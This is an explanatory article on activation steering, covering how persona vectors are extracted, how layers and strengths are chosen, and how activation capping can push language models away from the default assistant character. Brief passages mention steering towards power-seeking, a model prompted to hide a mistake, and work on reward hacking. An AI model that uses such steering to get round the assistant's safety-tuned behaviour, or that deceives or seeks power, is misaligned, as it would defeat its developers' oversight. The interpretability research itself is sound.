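# Steering language models away from the assistant character with activation directions

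## The assistant character and how steering acts on it

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers the model computes as it writes, without changing the user's text or the trained model. Researchers have used it to change the topic or mood of a text, how much a model flatters its user, and the character the model speaks as. A chatbot answers as a helpful AI assistant by default, and often keeps doing so after a user has asked it to be a lawyer or an economist. This is a problem for anyone who wants a convincing fictional character or a simulated customer.

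### From many voices to one

A chatbot begins as a base model, which developers train to predict what text comes next in books, news articles, code and forum threads. To predict well, the model needs some grasp of who is writing or acting. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a short story that the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed. In it, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, and he writes her a lukewarm reference. To continue the story plausibly, the model needs some representation of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. It likewise needs some representation of the politician when it continues a speech, or of the people arguing when it continues a forum thread. A base model can therefore continue text in many voices, none of which is its default.

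A base model can act as a rough assistant if the text it has to continue looks like a conversation with one. Askell and colleagues did this in 2021 with a prompt of fourteen sample conversations, which made a helpful reply the most likely continuation without changing the model. To make the effect permanent, developers train the model further on dialogues between a user and an assistant, reinforcing the replies they prefer. The assistant character is the speaker that this tuned model presents by default.

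A steering direction can hardly reach a character that no longer exists, so it matters whether the other voices survive this training. Marks and colleagues think they do. In their account, which they credit to several earlier writers, the later training selects and refines one character from a repertoire that the base model already had. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) offers some support. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues had the tuned version of Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, answer questions in a few hundred roles, then ran the same answers through the base version. The main axes along which the roles differed were nearly identical in the two models. Because the base model was processing text that the tuned model had written, the result shows that it already distinguishes these characters, but is weaker evidence that it would portray them in the same way. Marks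 and colleagues also caution that structures inherited from the base model may be easier for researchers to interpret than structures created by the later training, which would tilt the evidence towards their view. They are also unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains.

### Playing a part and becoming the character

A tuned model given a role can keep identifying as an AI, or it can take on the identity of a person in that role. The two can look similar, since a model that still identifies as an AI may do the role's work well. Lu and colleagues told Qwen 3 32B that it was a debugger and asked its name. The unsteered model answered that it was Qwen, a large-scale language model developed by Tongyi Lab, while the steered model answered that it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. When told that it was an economist and asked where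 it came from, the model named Alibaba without steering and São Paulo with it.

To count such cases, Lu and colleagues used a model judge, another language model that scores responses against written criteria. It labelled a response "fully role-playing" if the response took on the role and never mentioned being an AI, "somewhat role-playing" if it showed some attributes of the role but still identified as an AI, and "no role-playing" if it refused or ignored the role. For steering, the relevant persona range is the variety of characters a model can fully role-play. The label also depends on the question. A model asked for its opinion of people who take credit for others' work may have no reason to mention that it is an AI, so for their steering test Lu and colleagues asked questions like "Who are you?"

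A character can pass that test and still act like the assistant. *ANIMASK* (2026) describes a simulation that stops a book or script partway through its plot and has models play the characters from there. Across 40 stories and six models from different providers, the replays converged, and where the character and the underlying model differed, the model was more cautious. The review *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (2026) reports that simple role prompts work superficially, but the characters tend to break down over several turns. One fully role-played answer is therefore weak evidence that a model has permanently taken on a character.

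### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "truthfulness" might become "truth", "ful" and "ness". The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. The list that represents a token at a given layer is its activation. An activation has 1,600 numbers in GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019, and can have tens of thousands in large models.

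*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes these activations in the way most steering work relies on. Each token has a running total called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's original numbers and the layers' contributions so far. Attention, one part of each layer, carries information from one token's stream to another's. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

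This design makes the residual stream a convenient place to intervene. Layers already communicate by adding vectors (lists of numbers) to it, so later layers receive an experimenter's vector in the same form as any other contribution. The vector stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, and attention can carry its effects to later tokens. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do cancel earlier contributions. Their detailed analysis covered toy models of at most two layers, but the additive stream is part of the general architecture.

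### Directions, projection and cosine similarity

An activation of 1,600 numbers is a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions, but two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the model's text becomes more pirate-like as its activations move along the direction v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. In practice, researchers usually find a direction by averaging activations over responses with a property and subtracting the average over responses without it.

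The projection of an activation h on v measures how far h extends along v. When v has length 1, the projection is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries in h and v. For h = (4, 3) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the projection is 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8. Cosine similarity divides the projection by the length of h, giving a number between −1 and 1 that depends only on the angle between h and v.

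| Activation h | Length of h | Projection on v | Cosine similarity with v |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 5 | 4.8 | 0.96 |
| (8, 6) | 10 | 9.6 | 0.96 |
| (4, −3) | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling h doubles the projection and leaves the cosine alone. Researchers tend to use projection to follow a model's responses as a conversation goes on, and cosine similarity to ask whether two directions are nearly the same. Cosines that would look feeble on paper can mean something in a large space. Two directions drawn at random in 1,600 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.025 in size, so 0.3 is far from chance. (Real activations do not scatter evenly in all directions, so the comparison is only a rough one.)

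A large projection shows that the direction and the property occur together in the text examined, but not that pushing along the direction will produce the property. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) treats reading a direction and controlling a model with it as different tasks, and warns that what works for reading may fail for control. Establishing a causal effect requires intervening and looking at the output.

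### The steering formula

The basic intervention is a single addition:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation of one token at a chosen layer, v is the direction, and α is the steering strength, which the experimenter sets. The result h' replaces h, and the rest of the model runs from there. If h = (4, −3), whose projection on the pirate direction v is 0, and α = 5, then h' = (4 + 3, −3 + 4) = (7, 1). The projection on v has risen by exactly α, to 5, while the part of h at right angles to v is unchanged. That part holds whatever else the activation encodes, such as the subject of the sentence, and leaving it alone is much of the method's appeal. The output may still stop making sense, because the later layers are not linear and may respond badly to an activation far from any that occurred in training.

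A negative α moves the activation in the opposite direction. With α = −5, the same h becomes (1, −7), and its projection falls to −5. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents negative steering as a possible remedy for unwanted traits introduced by fine-tuning. Negative steering can also move a model away from the assistant character, its default speaker, without specifying a replacement.

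The size of a step depends on the length of v as well as on α, so two papers that both report a strength of 2 may be describing steps of very different sizes. If the experimenter had left v unscaled, say at (3, 4), then α = 1 would have produced the same step as α = 5 did above. Lu and colleagues scale their steps to the average length of the model's activations at the chosen layer, whereas other researchers multiply the vector they got from the subtraction without rescaling it.

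The formula also makes the same change to the activations whatever the text is about. Zou and colleagues list this as a drawback of fixed directions. They got stronger control by computing a new vector for each input from a pair of contrasting prompts, but this requires more computation during generation.

Prompting and fine-tuning also change activations, but indirectly. A prompt adds text to the input, from which the unchanged weights compute different activations. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so every later input produces different activations without added text. Steering edits the activations themselves partway through the computation and leaves the input and weights unchanged, so setting α to 0 immediately restores the original model. Steering can also be combined with either method. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023)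 steered models that already had a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) and others that they had fine-tuned. For several behaviours, adding steering shifted the model further than prompting or fine-tuning alone.

### Early history

Image researchers were shifting activations along a "smile" direction by 2016, but early methods for text needed a separate classifier or a round of optimisation. In 2023 Turner, Thiergart and colleagues showed in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* that one pair of prompts could be enough. Their method, activation addition, subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the difference while a model continued the words "I hate you because". The model produced a declaration of love. That October, Zou and colleagues grouped methods for reading and controlling a model's internal representations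 under the name representation engineering, and applied them to honesty, emotion and power-seeking. Panickssery and colleagues followed in December with contrastive activation addition, which appeared at the ACL conference in August 2024. They judged a single pair of prompts unreliable, so they averaged over hundreds, and they worked mainly on the chat versions of Llama 2. In May 2024 the public could try something similar for 24 hours in Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with an amplified internal feature for the bridge. Willison (2024), in *Golden Gate Claude*, asked it for pelican names and got "Golden Gate" first. When asked what it imagined it looked like, the model would describe the bridge, so amplifying a feature for a landmark had changed how the model described itself. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) then targeted character traits, using an automated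 procedure that turns a written description of a trait into a direction for it, on two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

### Why steering needs access to activations

To steer a model, a user has to record its activations to find a direction, then change the activations at every step of generation. Panickssery and colleagues did both by loading Llama 2 on their own hardware and modifying the model's code. Tools have since made this easier. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) presents a plug-in for vLLM, a program for running language models, that reads the vector, strength and layers from a configuration file and lets the user override them for each request. Both approaches require the user to run the model.

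A closed model runs on its developer's machines, and customers send and receive text but cannot add αv to its activations. Golden Gate Claude was a closed model, but its own developer steered it. Everyone else can normally use only prompts, or fine-tuning where the developer sells it. So nearly all the evidence on steering characters comes from open-weight models such as Gemma, Qwen and Llama, whose developers publish the weights.

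It is unsettled how much a user loses by having only prompts. Turner and colleagues hypothesised that the loss could be large. In their example, a model has learned to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians, but no text in its training was both eloquent and mathematical. Perhaps no prompt would bring out the combination, while steering might activate both abilities together. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) supports the general point that an effect achieved through activations may not be achievable with any prompt. However, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reports a search for strings of text that, appended to a prompt, imitate the activations of a steered model. For a vector that made models answer in German, such a string reproduced the effect almost perfectly and transferred well to other models. Using the string required no access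 to a model's internals at generation time. The match was weaker for the other behaviour in the study, and neither behaviour was a character.

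## Extracting a direction for a trait or character

Steering a model towards a character requires a direction for that character, which Anthropic's persona-vector procedure extracts from a written description. Anthropic tried the procedure mostly on malice, flattery and making up facts, but the steps are the same for a harmless trait such as an innkeeper's sarcasm. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, used the procedure to steer two other open models, and sarcasm was among the traits that worked in both.

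### The persona-vector procedure

The description comes first because a language model uses it to write the prompts, the questions and the judge's instructions. For the innkeeper it might be "sarcasm: saying the opposite of what one means, in a dry tone, to mock a person or a situation". A vaguer description, such as "is funny", would also cover puns and slapstick, and the direction would be an average of all these kinds of humor.

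From the description, the language model writes five pairs of opposed system prompts. One pair for the innkeeper could be:

- Positive: "You keep a roadside inn. Answer guests with dry sarcasm, and never say plainly what you could say with a barb."
- Negative: "You keep a roadside inn. Answer guests sincerely, and mean exactly what you say."

Using five wordings makes the result less dependent on any one phrase. The model that writes them apparently doesn't need to be large. *PERSONA* (2026) compared vectors for Llama 3 8B built from prompts written by several models, and the vectors from small open models still did well on a personality benchmark.

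The language model also writes 40 questions. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), which adapts the procedure, uses 20 to extract the vector and the other 20 to evaluate it, so the evaluation doesn't repeat the conversations that produced the vector. Each question should give the trait a chance to appear without asking for it. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked the model how it would support a close friend who had just lost a job, to bring out empathy or its absence. Questions for the innkeeper could include "Do you have a room for tonight?" and "Is the stew any good?"

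The model to be steered then answers every extraction question under every prompt. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original procedure repeats this ten times, giving 1,000 responses on each side. Karny and colleagues used only 400 in total per trait, sampling one response from Llama 3.2 3B for each combination of ten prompts and 40 questions.

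An instruction to be sarcastic doesn't guarantee a sarcastic answer, so a model judge scores how strongly each response expresses the trait, from 0 to 100. Karny and colleagues kept responses to positive prompts only if they scored above 50, and responses to negative prompts only if they scored below 50. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also requires every response to have a coherence score of at least 50, which removes gibberish. A cutoff of 50 is lenient, since a positive response at 51 and a negative one at 49 would both be kept despite hardly differing. When Lu and colleagues extracted vectors for 240 traits, they kept a trait only if at least ten prompt pairs produced scores 50 or more points apart.

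For each surviving response, the experimenter averages the activations of its tokens at a given layer. Subtracting the mean of the negative responses from the mean of the positive ones gives the persona vector, and the calculation is known as the difference of means:

v = (1/n⁺) Σ h(x⁺) − (1/n⁻) Σ h(x⁻)

Here h(x) is the average activation of response x, the sums run over the positive responses x⁺ and the negative responses x⁻, and n⁺ and n⁻ are the numbers of each that passed the judge. Repeating the calculation at every layer gives one vector per layer. Because h(x) is already an average, a long response counts no more than a short one.

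The responses, scores and activations below are invented. To keep the arithmetic simple, each activation has three numbers. The first rises with sarcasm, the second with the length of the response, and the third with talk of food, though the numbers in real activations have no such labels. If a response has three tokens with activations (4, 2, 1), (5, 1, 3) and (6, 3, 2), its average activation is (5, 2, 2).

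| Prompt | Question | Response | Trait score | Average activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Room | "On a festival night? Let me just evict the mayor." | 88 | (5, 2, 2) |
| Positive | Stew | "People have survived it. Most of them." | 74 | (7, 2, 4) |
| Negative | Room | "I'm sorry, we're full, but my sister has a spare bed." | 4 | (1, 2, 2) |
| Negative | Stew | "It's mutton and barley, and I made it this morning." | 6 | (3, 2, 4) |

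The positive responses average (6, 2, 3) and the negative ones average (2, 2, 3), so v = (4, 0, 0). The stew question raised the third number in both sets, and the subtraction cancelled that increase.

Researchers vary which tokens they average. For models that write out their reasoning before answering, *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) uses only the tokens after the reasoning. Another option is to use the activation of the prompt's last token, before the model has written anything. *Persona Matters* (2026) computes vectors from both prompts and responses, but uses the response averages in its experiments. Computing a vector from the prompt takes less compute because the model doesn't have to write any responses. However, the vector then reflects the instruction rather than the behaviour, and there are no responses for the judge to check.

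### Choosing the contrast

Both sides of the example feature an innkeeper, so the vector represents sarcasm and nothing about inns. Adding it to the default assistant would probably make the assistant sarcastic. An experimenter who wants the innkeeper character needs different contrast data.

| Positive set | Negative set | What the vector mostly contains |
|---|---|---|
| A sarcastic innkeeper | A sincere innkeeper | Sarcasm |
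| An innkeeper | The default assistant | Innkeeping, and whatever else separates a person from the assistant |
| One innkeeper | An average of other innkeepers | That innkeeper's own manner |

When the contrast is between a trait and its opposite, the wording of the negative prompt matters. Karny and colleagues contrasted empathy with active detachment, telling the model to dismiss the person's emotional state as irrelevant. The negative prompt in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* only asks the model to be helpful. To see the difference, let s, d and e be the mean activations of sarcastic, ordinary and earnest responses. Then

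s − e = (s − d) + (d − e)

The vector therefore combines a move from ordinary to sarcastic with a move from earnest to ordinary. If ordinary replies are already earnest, d − e is small and the choice hardly matters. If the negative prompt makes the innkeeper gush, much of the vector may just point away from gushing.

A similar decomposition applies to a role set against the default assistant. Let r be the mean activation of the innkeeper, a that of the assistant, and m the average over many different roles:

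r − a = (r − m) + (m − a)

The last term is the negative of the Assistant Axis, which Lu and colleagues computed from 275 roles. Every role vector made by subtracting a includes this term, whether the role is an innkeeper or a lawyer. This helps if the aim is to move the model away from the assistant, but it makes role vectors look more alike than the roles are. An innkeeper vector that works may also do so because of the shared term. Subtracting m instead of a leaves only what distinguishes the innkeeper from other characters.

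Contrasting two speakers who do the same job holds more constant, but it may leave little difference between them to extract. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) reports an attempt to build vectors for individual people. Retraining made the vectors more specific to each person, but across 710 people, a person's own vector predicted their held-out speech no better than no vector. An experimenter can also contrast the user with the assistant within one dialogue, which keeps the topic the same.

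A direction's effect can also depend on whether the contrast data describe a disposition or record the model's behavior. Kocielnik and colleagues built directions for risk-taking in nine ways and tested them on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured the models' self-reports on two personality and risk questionnaires, and their choices in two games where continuing to pursue a reward risks losing it. Directions from descriptions of risk-takers, including a version of the persona-vector procedure, beat random directions in 31 of 40 questionnaire comparisons and in none of the 40 game comparisons. Directions from the model's own cautious and bold choices beat random ones in all 16 game comparisons, but had weak and inconsistent effects on the questionnaires. The study covers only one disposition and only single decisions. If the result holds for other traits, a model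 steered with descriptions of an innkeeper could describe itself convincingly as one while still making the choices the assistant would make.

### How topic, length and format leak in

Subtraction only removes what the two sets have in common on average. Suppose the sarcastic innkeeper had also rambled, so that the second number was 5 in both positive responses. The vector would then be (4, 3, 0), whose cosine similarity with the clean (4, 0, 0) is 0.8. Steering with it would add three units of response length for every four of sarcasm, and scoring the output only for sarcasm wouldn't reveal the added length.

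Topic gets into the vector most obviously when the two sets answer different questions, but the filter can cause the same problem. If the judge had rejected the sarcastic answer about the room and kept the other three responses, the vector would have been (7, 2, 4) − (2, 2, 3) = (5, 0, 1), and steering would have made the innkeeper talk about food. Dropping the sincere answer about the room as well restores (4, 0, 0). It is therefore safer to discard both answers to a question when either fails.

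Differences in format are a particular risk when the negative set comes from the default assistant. Chat models often answer in headings and bulleted lists, while an innkeeper character would speak in ordinary sentences, and much of the vector may encode that change from lists to prose. It helps to request two or three sentences of plain text for both sets, and to compare their average lengths before subtracting their activations.

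Kocielnik and colleagues measured the effect of such leaks. One of their prompts told the model to take maximum risks and flip as many cards as possible. Directions built from instructions like this seemed to be the only ones that changed both the questionnaires and the games. The researchers then computed twelve directions for surface features, such as large quantities, task wording and response format, and removed them from the vectors. The instruction-based directions kept only 32% of their effect on the games (95% confidence interval 18% to 47%), compared with 74% for directions based on the model's own choices. Most of the loss came from removing the quantity features, so much of the apparent increase in risk-taking was a shift towards larger numbers.

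To remove a feature, the researcher subtracts the vector's projection on it:

v' = v − (v · q)q

Here q is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1. For the rambling innkeeper, v = (4, 3, 0) and q = (0, 1, 0), so v · q = 3 and v' = (4, 0, 0). This subtraction only works for features that someone has thought to list. It can also remove part of the trait itself, since sarcastic people may in fact be terse. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that their quantity features could be part of the policy requested in the prompt.

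Training can link a trait to other, unwanted traits, and matching the contrast data won't remove those links. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about invented characters with two unrelated behaviours, such as loving both owls and acacia trees. Steering a model towards one of a character's behaviours could bring out the other. Similarly, if sarcastic innkeepers in a model's training data tend to be greedy, a sarcasm vector extracted from matched data may still produce a greedy innkeeper.

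Vectors extracted under different names and with different prompts may not capture distinct things, but an experimenter who extracts several can at least check that they differ. Herrmann and colleagues extracted eight vectors for styles of reasoning, such as planner, solver and verifier. The solver and verifier vectors had an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.75, and the eight together covered the equivalent of only 1.9 to 3.7 independent directions, depending on the model. Projections onto them predicted whether an answer would be correct no more clearly than projections onto random directions did.

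### Learning a direction by preference optimisation

A direction can also come from training. The experimenter keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the entries of v to make wanted responses more likely and unwanted ones less likely. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* after finding a fault in contrastive activation addition, which at the time took its activations from the letter of a multiple-choice answer. In one of their examples, the question was whether to claim some buried gold in secret. The researchers appended the letter for claiming it, added the wealth-seeking vector, and let Llama 2 continue. The model advised against claiming the gold, so the activation at the letter evidently didn't represent the behaviour that the letter stood for.

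Their method needs a set of questions, each with one complete response that shows the target behaviour (r_T) and one that shows the opposite (r_O). For each question, the loss is

L(v) = −log σ( β log[p_v(r_T) / p_0(r_T)] − β log[p_v(r_O) / p_0(r_O)] )

Here p_v(r) is the probability that the model gives response r with v added to its activations, and p_0(r) is the probability without it. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the steered model departs from the original. With v = 0, both ratios are 1, so σ(0) = 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If v doubles the probability of r_T and halves that of r_O, and β = 1, the expression in the outer brackets is log 4, so σ = 0.8 and the loss drops to 0.22. Training adjusts v in small steps to lower the average loss. Cao and colleagues also flip the sign of v at random, swapping r_T and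 r_O when they do, so that −v comes to produce the opposite behaviour.

On Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, learned vectors moved four character traits over a wider range than vectors from subtraction did. For power-seeking in Llama 2, adding the vector raised the average score from 1.67 to 2.38 on a four-point scale, and subtracting it lowered the score to 1.2. When asked whether it would like to be president, the model still introduced itself as a helpful and honest assistant at normal steering strength. At double strength, it said yes and spoke "as an American". This is only one example, but it shows that a trait vector can displace the assistant even when the contrast data contains no role. The comparison doesn't establish that learning beats the newer form of subtraction, because it predates persona vectors. These partly meet the original objection by averaging over responses that the model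 wrote and a judge checked.

Lee, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs*, applied preference optimisation to online mathematics lessons by 21 real tutors. They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on all the tutors together, to get a model that wrote like an average tutor. At each turn of a lesson, the real tutor's message was the preferred response and the fine-tuned model's message was the rejected one. Training produced one direction shared by all the tutors and, for each tutor, a positive number δ that scaled it. Tutors with a low δ tended to encourage students and take them through each step, while those with a high δ were brisk.

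In the middle of a lesson, where most of the teaching happens, steering raised the similarity in meaning to the real tutor's messages from 0.385 to 0.426, and a model judge preferred the steered message 58.7% of the time. In the opening turns, which are mostly greetings, similarity fell from 0.392 to 0.321. Lee and colleagues didn't compare the method with prompting or use human raters. The vector may also not have captured 21 separate characters. Judging by the fitted values, a typical tutor's δ was only about a tenth above or below the average, so the model received nearly the same push whichever tutor it was imitating. Since a person wrote every preferred message and a model wrote every rejected one, much of that push may be towards human-sounding text.

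Learning a direction doesn't prevent other traits, such as message length, from leaking into it either. The loss uses the log probability of a whole response, which is summed over its tokens, so long messages could contribute more than short ones. The steered tutor wrote longer messages at full strength, and Lee and colleagues used half strength for their examples.

The main benefit of learning a direction is that training rewards an effect on the model's output, whereas subtraction finds a difference in activations whose effect the experimenter must test afterwards. Learning can use transcripts of real people, so the model never has to act out the character, and subtraction can too if the experimenter runs the transcripts through the model. Learning a direction requires a training run and a set of paired responses, and the vector may reflect quirks of the loss function.

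### How extraction fails

Experimenters can spot most failures at this stage by looking at all of the judge's scores before filtering. When a model declines a role, its responses to the positive prompt have trait scores near 0 but high coherence scores, because refusals are coherent text. In an extreme case, Zeng and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b refused to write any positive examples for an openly malicious trait, which left the positive set empty. With a harmless character, such as an innkeeper, the model is more likely to comply only partly, explaining that it is an AI and has no inn but offering to suggest some witty replies.

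If the model can play the character only occasionally, the trait scores are spread out and just a few exceed 50. The subtraction still returns a vector, but a noisy one. An average over ten independent responses has about ten times the random error of an average over 1,000, and the ten may come from only two or three questions. Low coherence scores suggest instead that the prompt doesn't suit the model. For example, a base model hasn't learned to obey a system prompt, so *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* describes a character called Alex in the third person, sets up a situation that begins "If Alex", and lets the base model continue the text.

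Sometimes the assistant already has the trait. Zeng and colleagues tested 53 traits on Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20b, and classed a trait as natural if the unsteered model scored at least 70 and steering added no more than 10 points. All nine task-related traits, such as being resourceful or collaborative, were natural in both models. Traits like these may cause trouble in the negative set, if the model stays collaborative when told not to be and its responses score above 50. A quick way to check for a natural trait is to score 20 to 40 ordinary responses before extracting a direction. A simple rule based on that score and on whether the model refuses matched the full test for 92.5% of traits on Qwen3 8B and 88.5% on gpt-oss-20b.

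Caricature is harder to catch because caricatured responses get trait scores near 100 and good coherence scores. An innkeeper who sneers in every sentence will outscore one who makes a single dry remark, and the filter sets a minimum score but no maximum. If the judge counts only open mockery as sarcasm, subtler responses score below 50 and the filter removes them. High scores after steering don't rule out caricature either. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, steering produced some of its largest gains on exaggerated styles, with hyperbole among the top five traits in both models. To check for caricature, the experimenter can read a sample of the responses that pass the filter, or ask the judge a second question, such as whether a reader would find the character believable.

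## Setting the layer, strength and form of the intervention

To steer with the extracted vectors, the experimenter chooses one or more layers, the tokens to change and a strength. The experimenter also decides whether to shift every token by the same amount or to shift each one only as far as necessary to reach a bound.

### Choosing the layer

The choice of layer comes before the choice of strength, α, because activations differ in length between layers, so the same α can change them slightly at one layer and drastically at another. Most researchers start near the middle of the model. Lu and colleagues added their vectors at one middle layer, and *Persona Matters* uses a single layer about halfway through the model for every trait. The best layer varies between models, and sometimes between traits in the same model.

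A layer where a trait is easy to detect may still be a poor place to steer. In *Mind Your Own Role*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied whether models kept to an assigned role. In both models they tested, late-layer activations still showed clearly whether the model was keeping to its role, but steering there had little effect. They suggest that early layers haven't yet developed a representation of the role, and that late-layer representations may respond less to steering.

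Nearby layers can also behave differently. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) added a compassion vector to Llama 3.3 70B. Of the model's 80 layers, layer 29 gave the best result, but steering at high strengths beyond layer 30 severely damaged the text's coherence.

Steering at several layers increases the total change to the residual stream, because each addition stays in it. If the vectors at eight neighbouring layers point roughly the same way, adding a small step at each has about the same effect as adding one step eight times as long, less whatever the later layers cancel. An experimenter who moves from one layer to eight should therefore start again from a much lower strength.

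### Choosing the tokens

The experimenter can steer the prompt's tokens, the response's tokens, or both. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) compares four options. On a Llama model, the largest strength it used was 3 for all tokens, 5 for all prompt tokens, and 80 for either the response tokens alone or the last prompt token alone. Much of a vector's effect apparently comes through the prompt, whose steered activations influence every token that follows.

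Herbster and colleagues compared steering every token with steering only the response. They instructed Llama 3.3 70B in a system prompt to hide a mistake, then steered it towards honesty at the same layer and strength in both conditions. Honesty rose from 24 to 75 out of 100 when they steered every token, but only to 38 when they steered the response alone. Coherence was 89 and 91 respectively. In a similar test, they prompted the model to reply dismissively. Steering every token gave a compassion score of 78 and a coherence score of 87, compared with 62 and 93 for steering the response alone.

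In both tests the prompt worked against the vector, so steering the prompt's tokens could weaken the instruction. People who want a character usually write a prompt that asks for it, which may make the gap smaller. Steering only the response also leaves the model's processing of the user's message unchanged. When the prompt describes the character, steering only the response is a reasonable first choice, and steering the prompt's tokens is the next thing to try if the effect is too weak.

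### Units of strength

Papers report strengths of 0.2, 2 and 2,000, depending on what α multiplies:

- **A raw vector.** *Persona Matters* multiplies the difference of means as it stands, with α = 2 for every model. Along this vector, α = 1 is the distance between the average negative response and the average positive one, so more extreme contrast prompts produce a longer step.
- **A unit vector.** Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, scale each vector to length 1, so α is the length of the step. They tried values up to 5,000 on Gemma 2 27B but only up to 500 on Qwen 3 32B, whose activations are shorter at the layer they steered.
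- **A vector scaled to the activations.** For Lu and colleagues, α is a fraction of the average activation length, or norm, at the layer.

Suppose the average norm at a layer is 100 and the raw vector has length 10. The same step of 20 would then appear as three different strengths:

| What α multiplies | Length of that vector | α for a step of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The raw difference of means | 10 | 2 |
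| The unit vector | 1 | 20 |
| The unit vector times the average norm | 100 | 0.2 |

*Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a different unit for strength, a fraction of the average peak activation of the features it steers. The unit of α can also change within one paper. Herbster and colleagues got similar honesty scores, 75 and 77, from two methods with α = 4 and α = 36. The α values differ because the first method measures α in gaps between the average honest and dishonest responses, and the second measures it in standard deviations.

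Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, recommends reporting the step relative to the activations alongside α:

η = |α| · ‖v‖ / r

Here ‖v‖ is the length of the vector that α multiplies, and r is the average norm of unsteered activations at the layer. All three rows of the table have η = 0.2, which Raj also used to compare the effects of steering at different depths.

To see what this step does, take an activation h with norm 100 and a projection of 5 on the unit vector v. Its cosine similarity with v is 5/100 = 0.05. Adding 20v raises the projection to 25. The new norm is

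‖h + 20v‖ = √(100² + 2 × 20 × 5 + 20²) = √10,600 ≈ 103

and the new cosine similarity is 25/103 ≈ 0.24. The activation is only 3% longer, but its projection is five times what it was. Whether 25 is extreme depends on the direction. If ordinary responses have projections between −10 and 15, the step has taken the activation outside its usual range, and if they run from −40 to 60, it hasn't. It is therefore worth recording the spread of projections as well as the norm.

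*Persona Matters* reports that steering with α = 2 changed the quality of short exam answers by an average of 0.172 on a 0-to-1 scale for Qwen3 4B, but by only 0.021 for Qwen3 32B. The larger model may be harder to disturb, or its vectors may have been shorter relative to its activations, and α alone isn't enough to tell which. Reporting η would help, but papers should also state the number of tokens and layers steered, which η doesn't include.

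### Adding a fixed amount or setting a bound

A fixed addition pushes every token equally, including those that already express the character strongly. The alternative is to set a bound on the projection and change only the activations that fall on the wrong side of it. Lu and colleagues did this with a method they call activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

In this formula, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h on it, and τ is the threshold. If the projection is above τ, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the projection is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to raise it to τ. The method sets a floor on the projection, despite its name. Lu and colleagues used it to keep models close to the assistant character.

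Replacing min with max turns the floor into a ceiling, which would hold a model away from the assistant. The table uses v = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 3:

| Activation h | Projection | Result with min | Result with max |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 4.8 | (4, 3), projection 4.8 | (2.92, 1.56), projection 3 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | (5.8, −0.6), projection 3 | (4, −3), projection 0 |

Lu and colleagues mention the max version in a footnote, but nobody appears to have published a test of it on the Assistant Axis. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) applies the same operation, a ceiling, to directions for unwanted reasoning, at one layer and on every token of the reasoning. Subtracting a fixed amount pushes activations even further out on tokens where the model has already left the assistant character, and a ceiling on the Assistant Axis might avoid this.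 As with negative steering, the prompt or a second vector would have to supply the replacement character.

A bound still requires tuning the threshold τ and the layers it applies to. Lu and colleagues compared thresholds at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the projections in their role-playing data, and the 25th gave the best balance between preventing harm and preserving capabilities. They also had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect. The best ranges were 8 neighbouring layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 in Llama 3.3 70B, at middle to late depths. For a ceiling, a natural starting τ would be the upper end of the projections found in fully role-played responses. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that thresholds calibrated in English don't transfer to other languages, so a character who speaks another language probably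 needs a separate τ.

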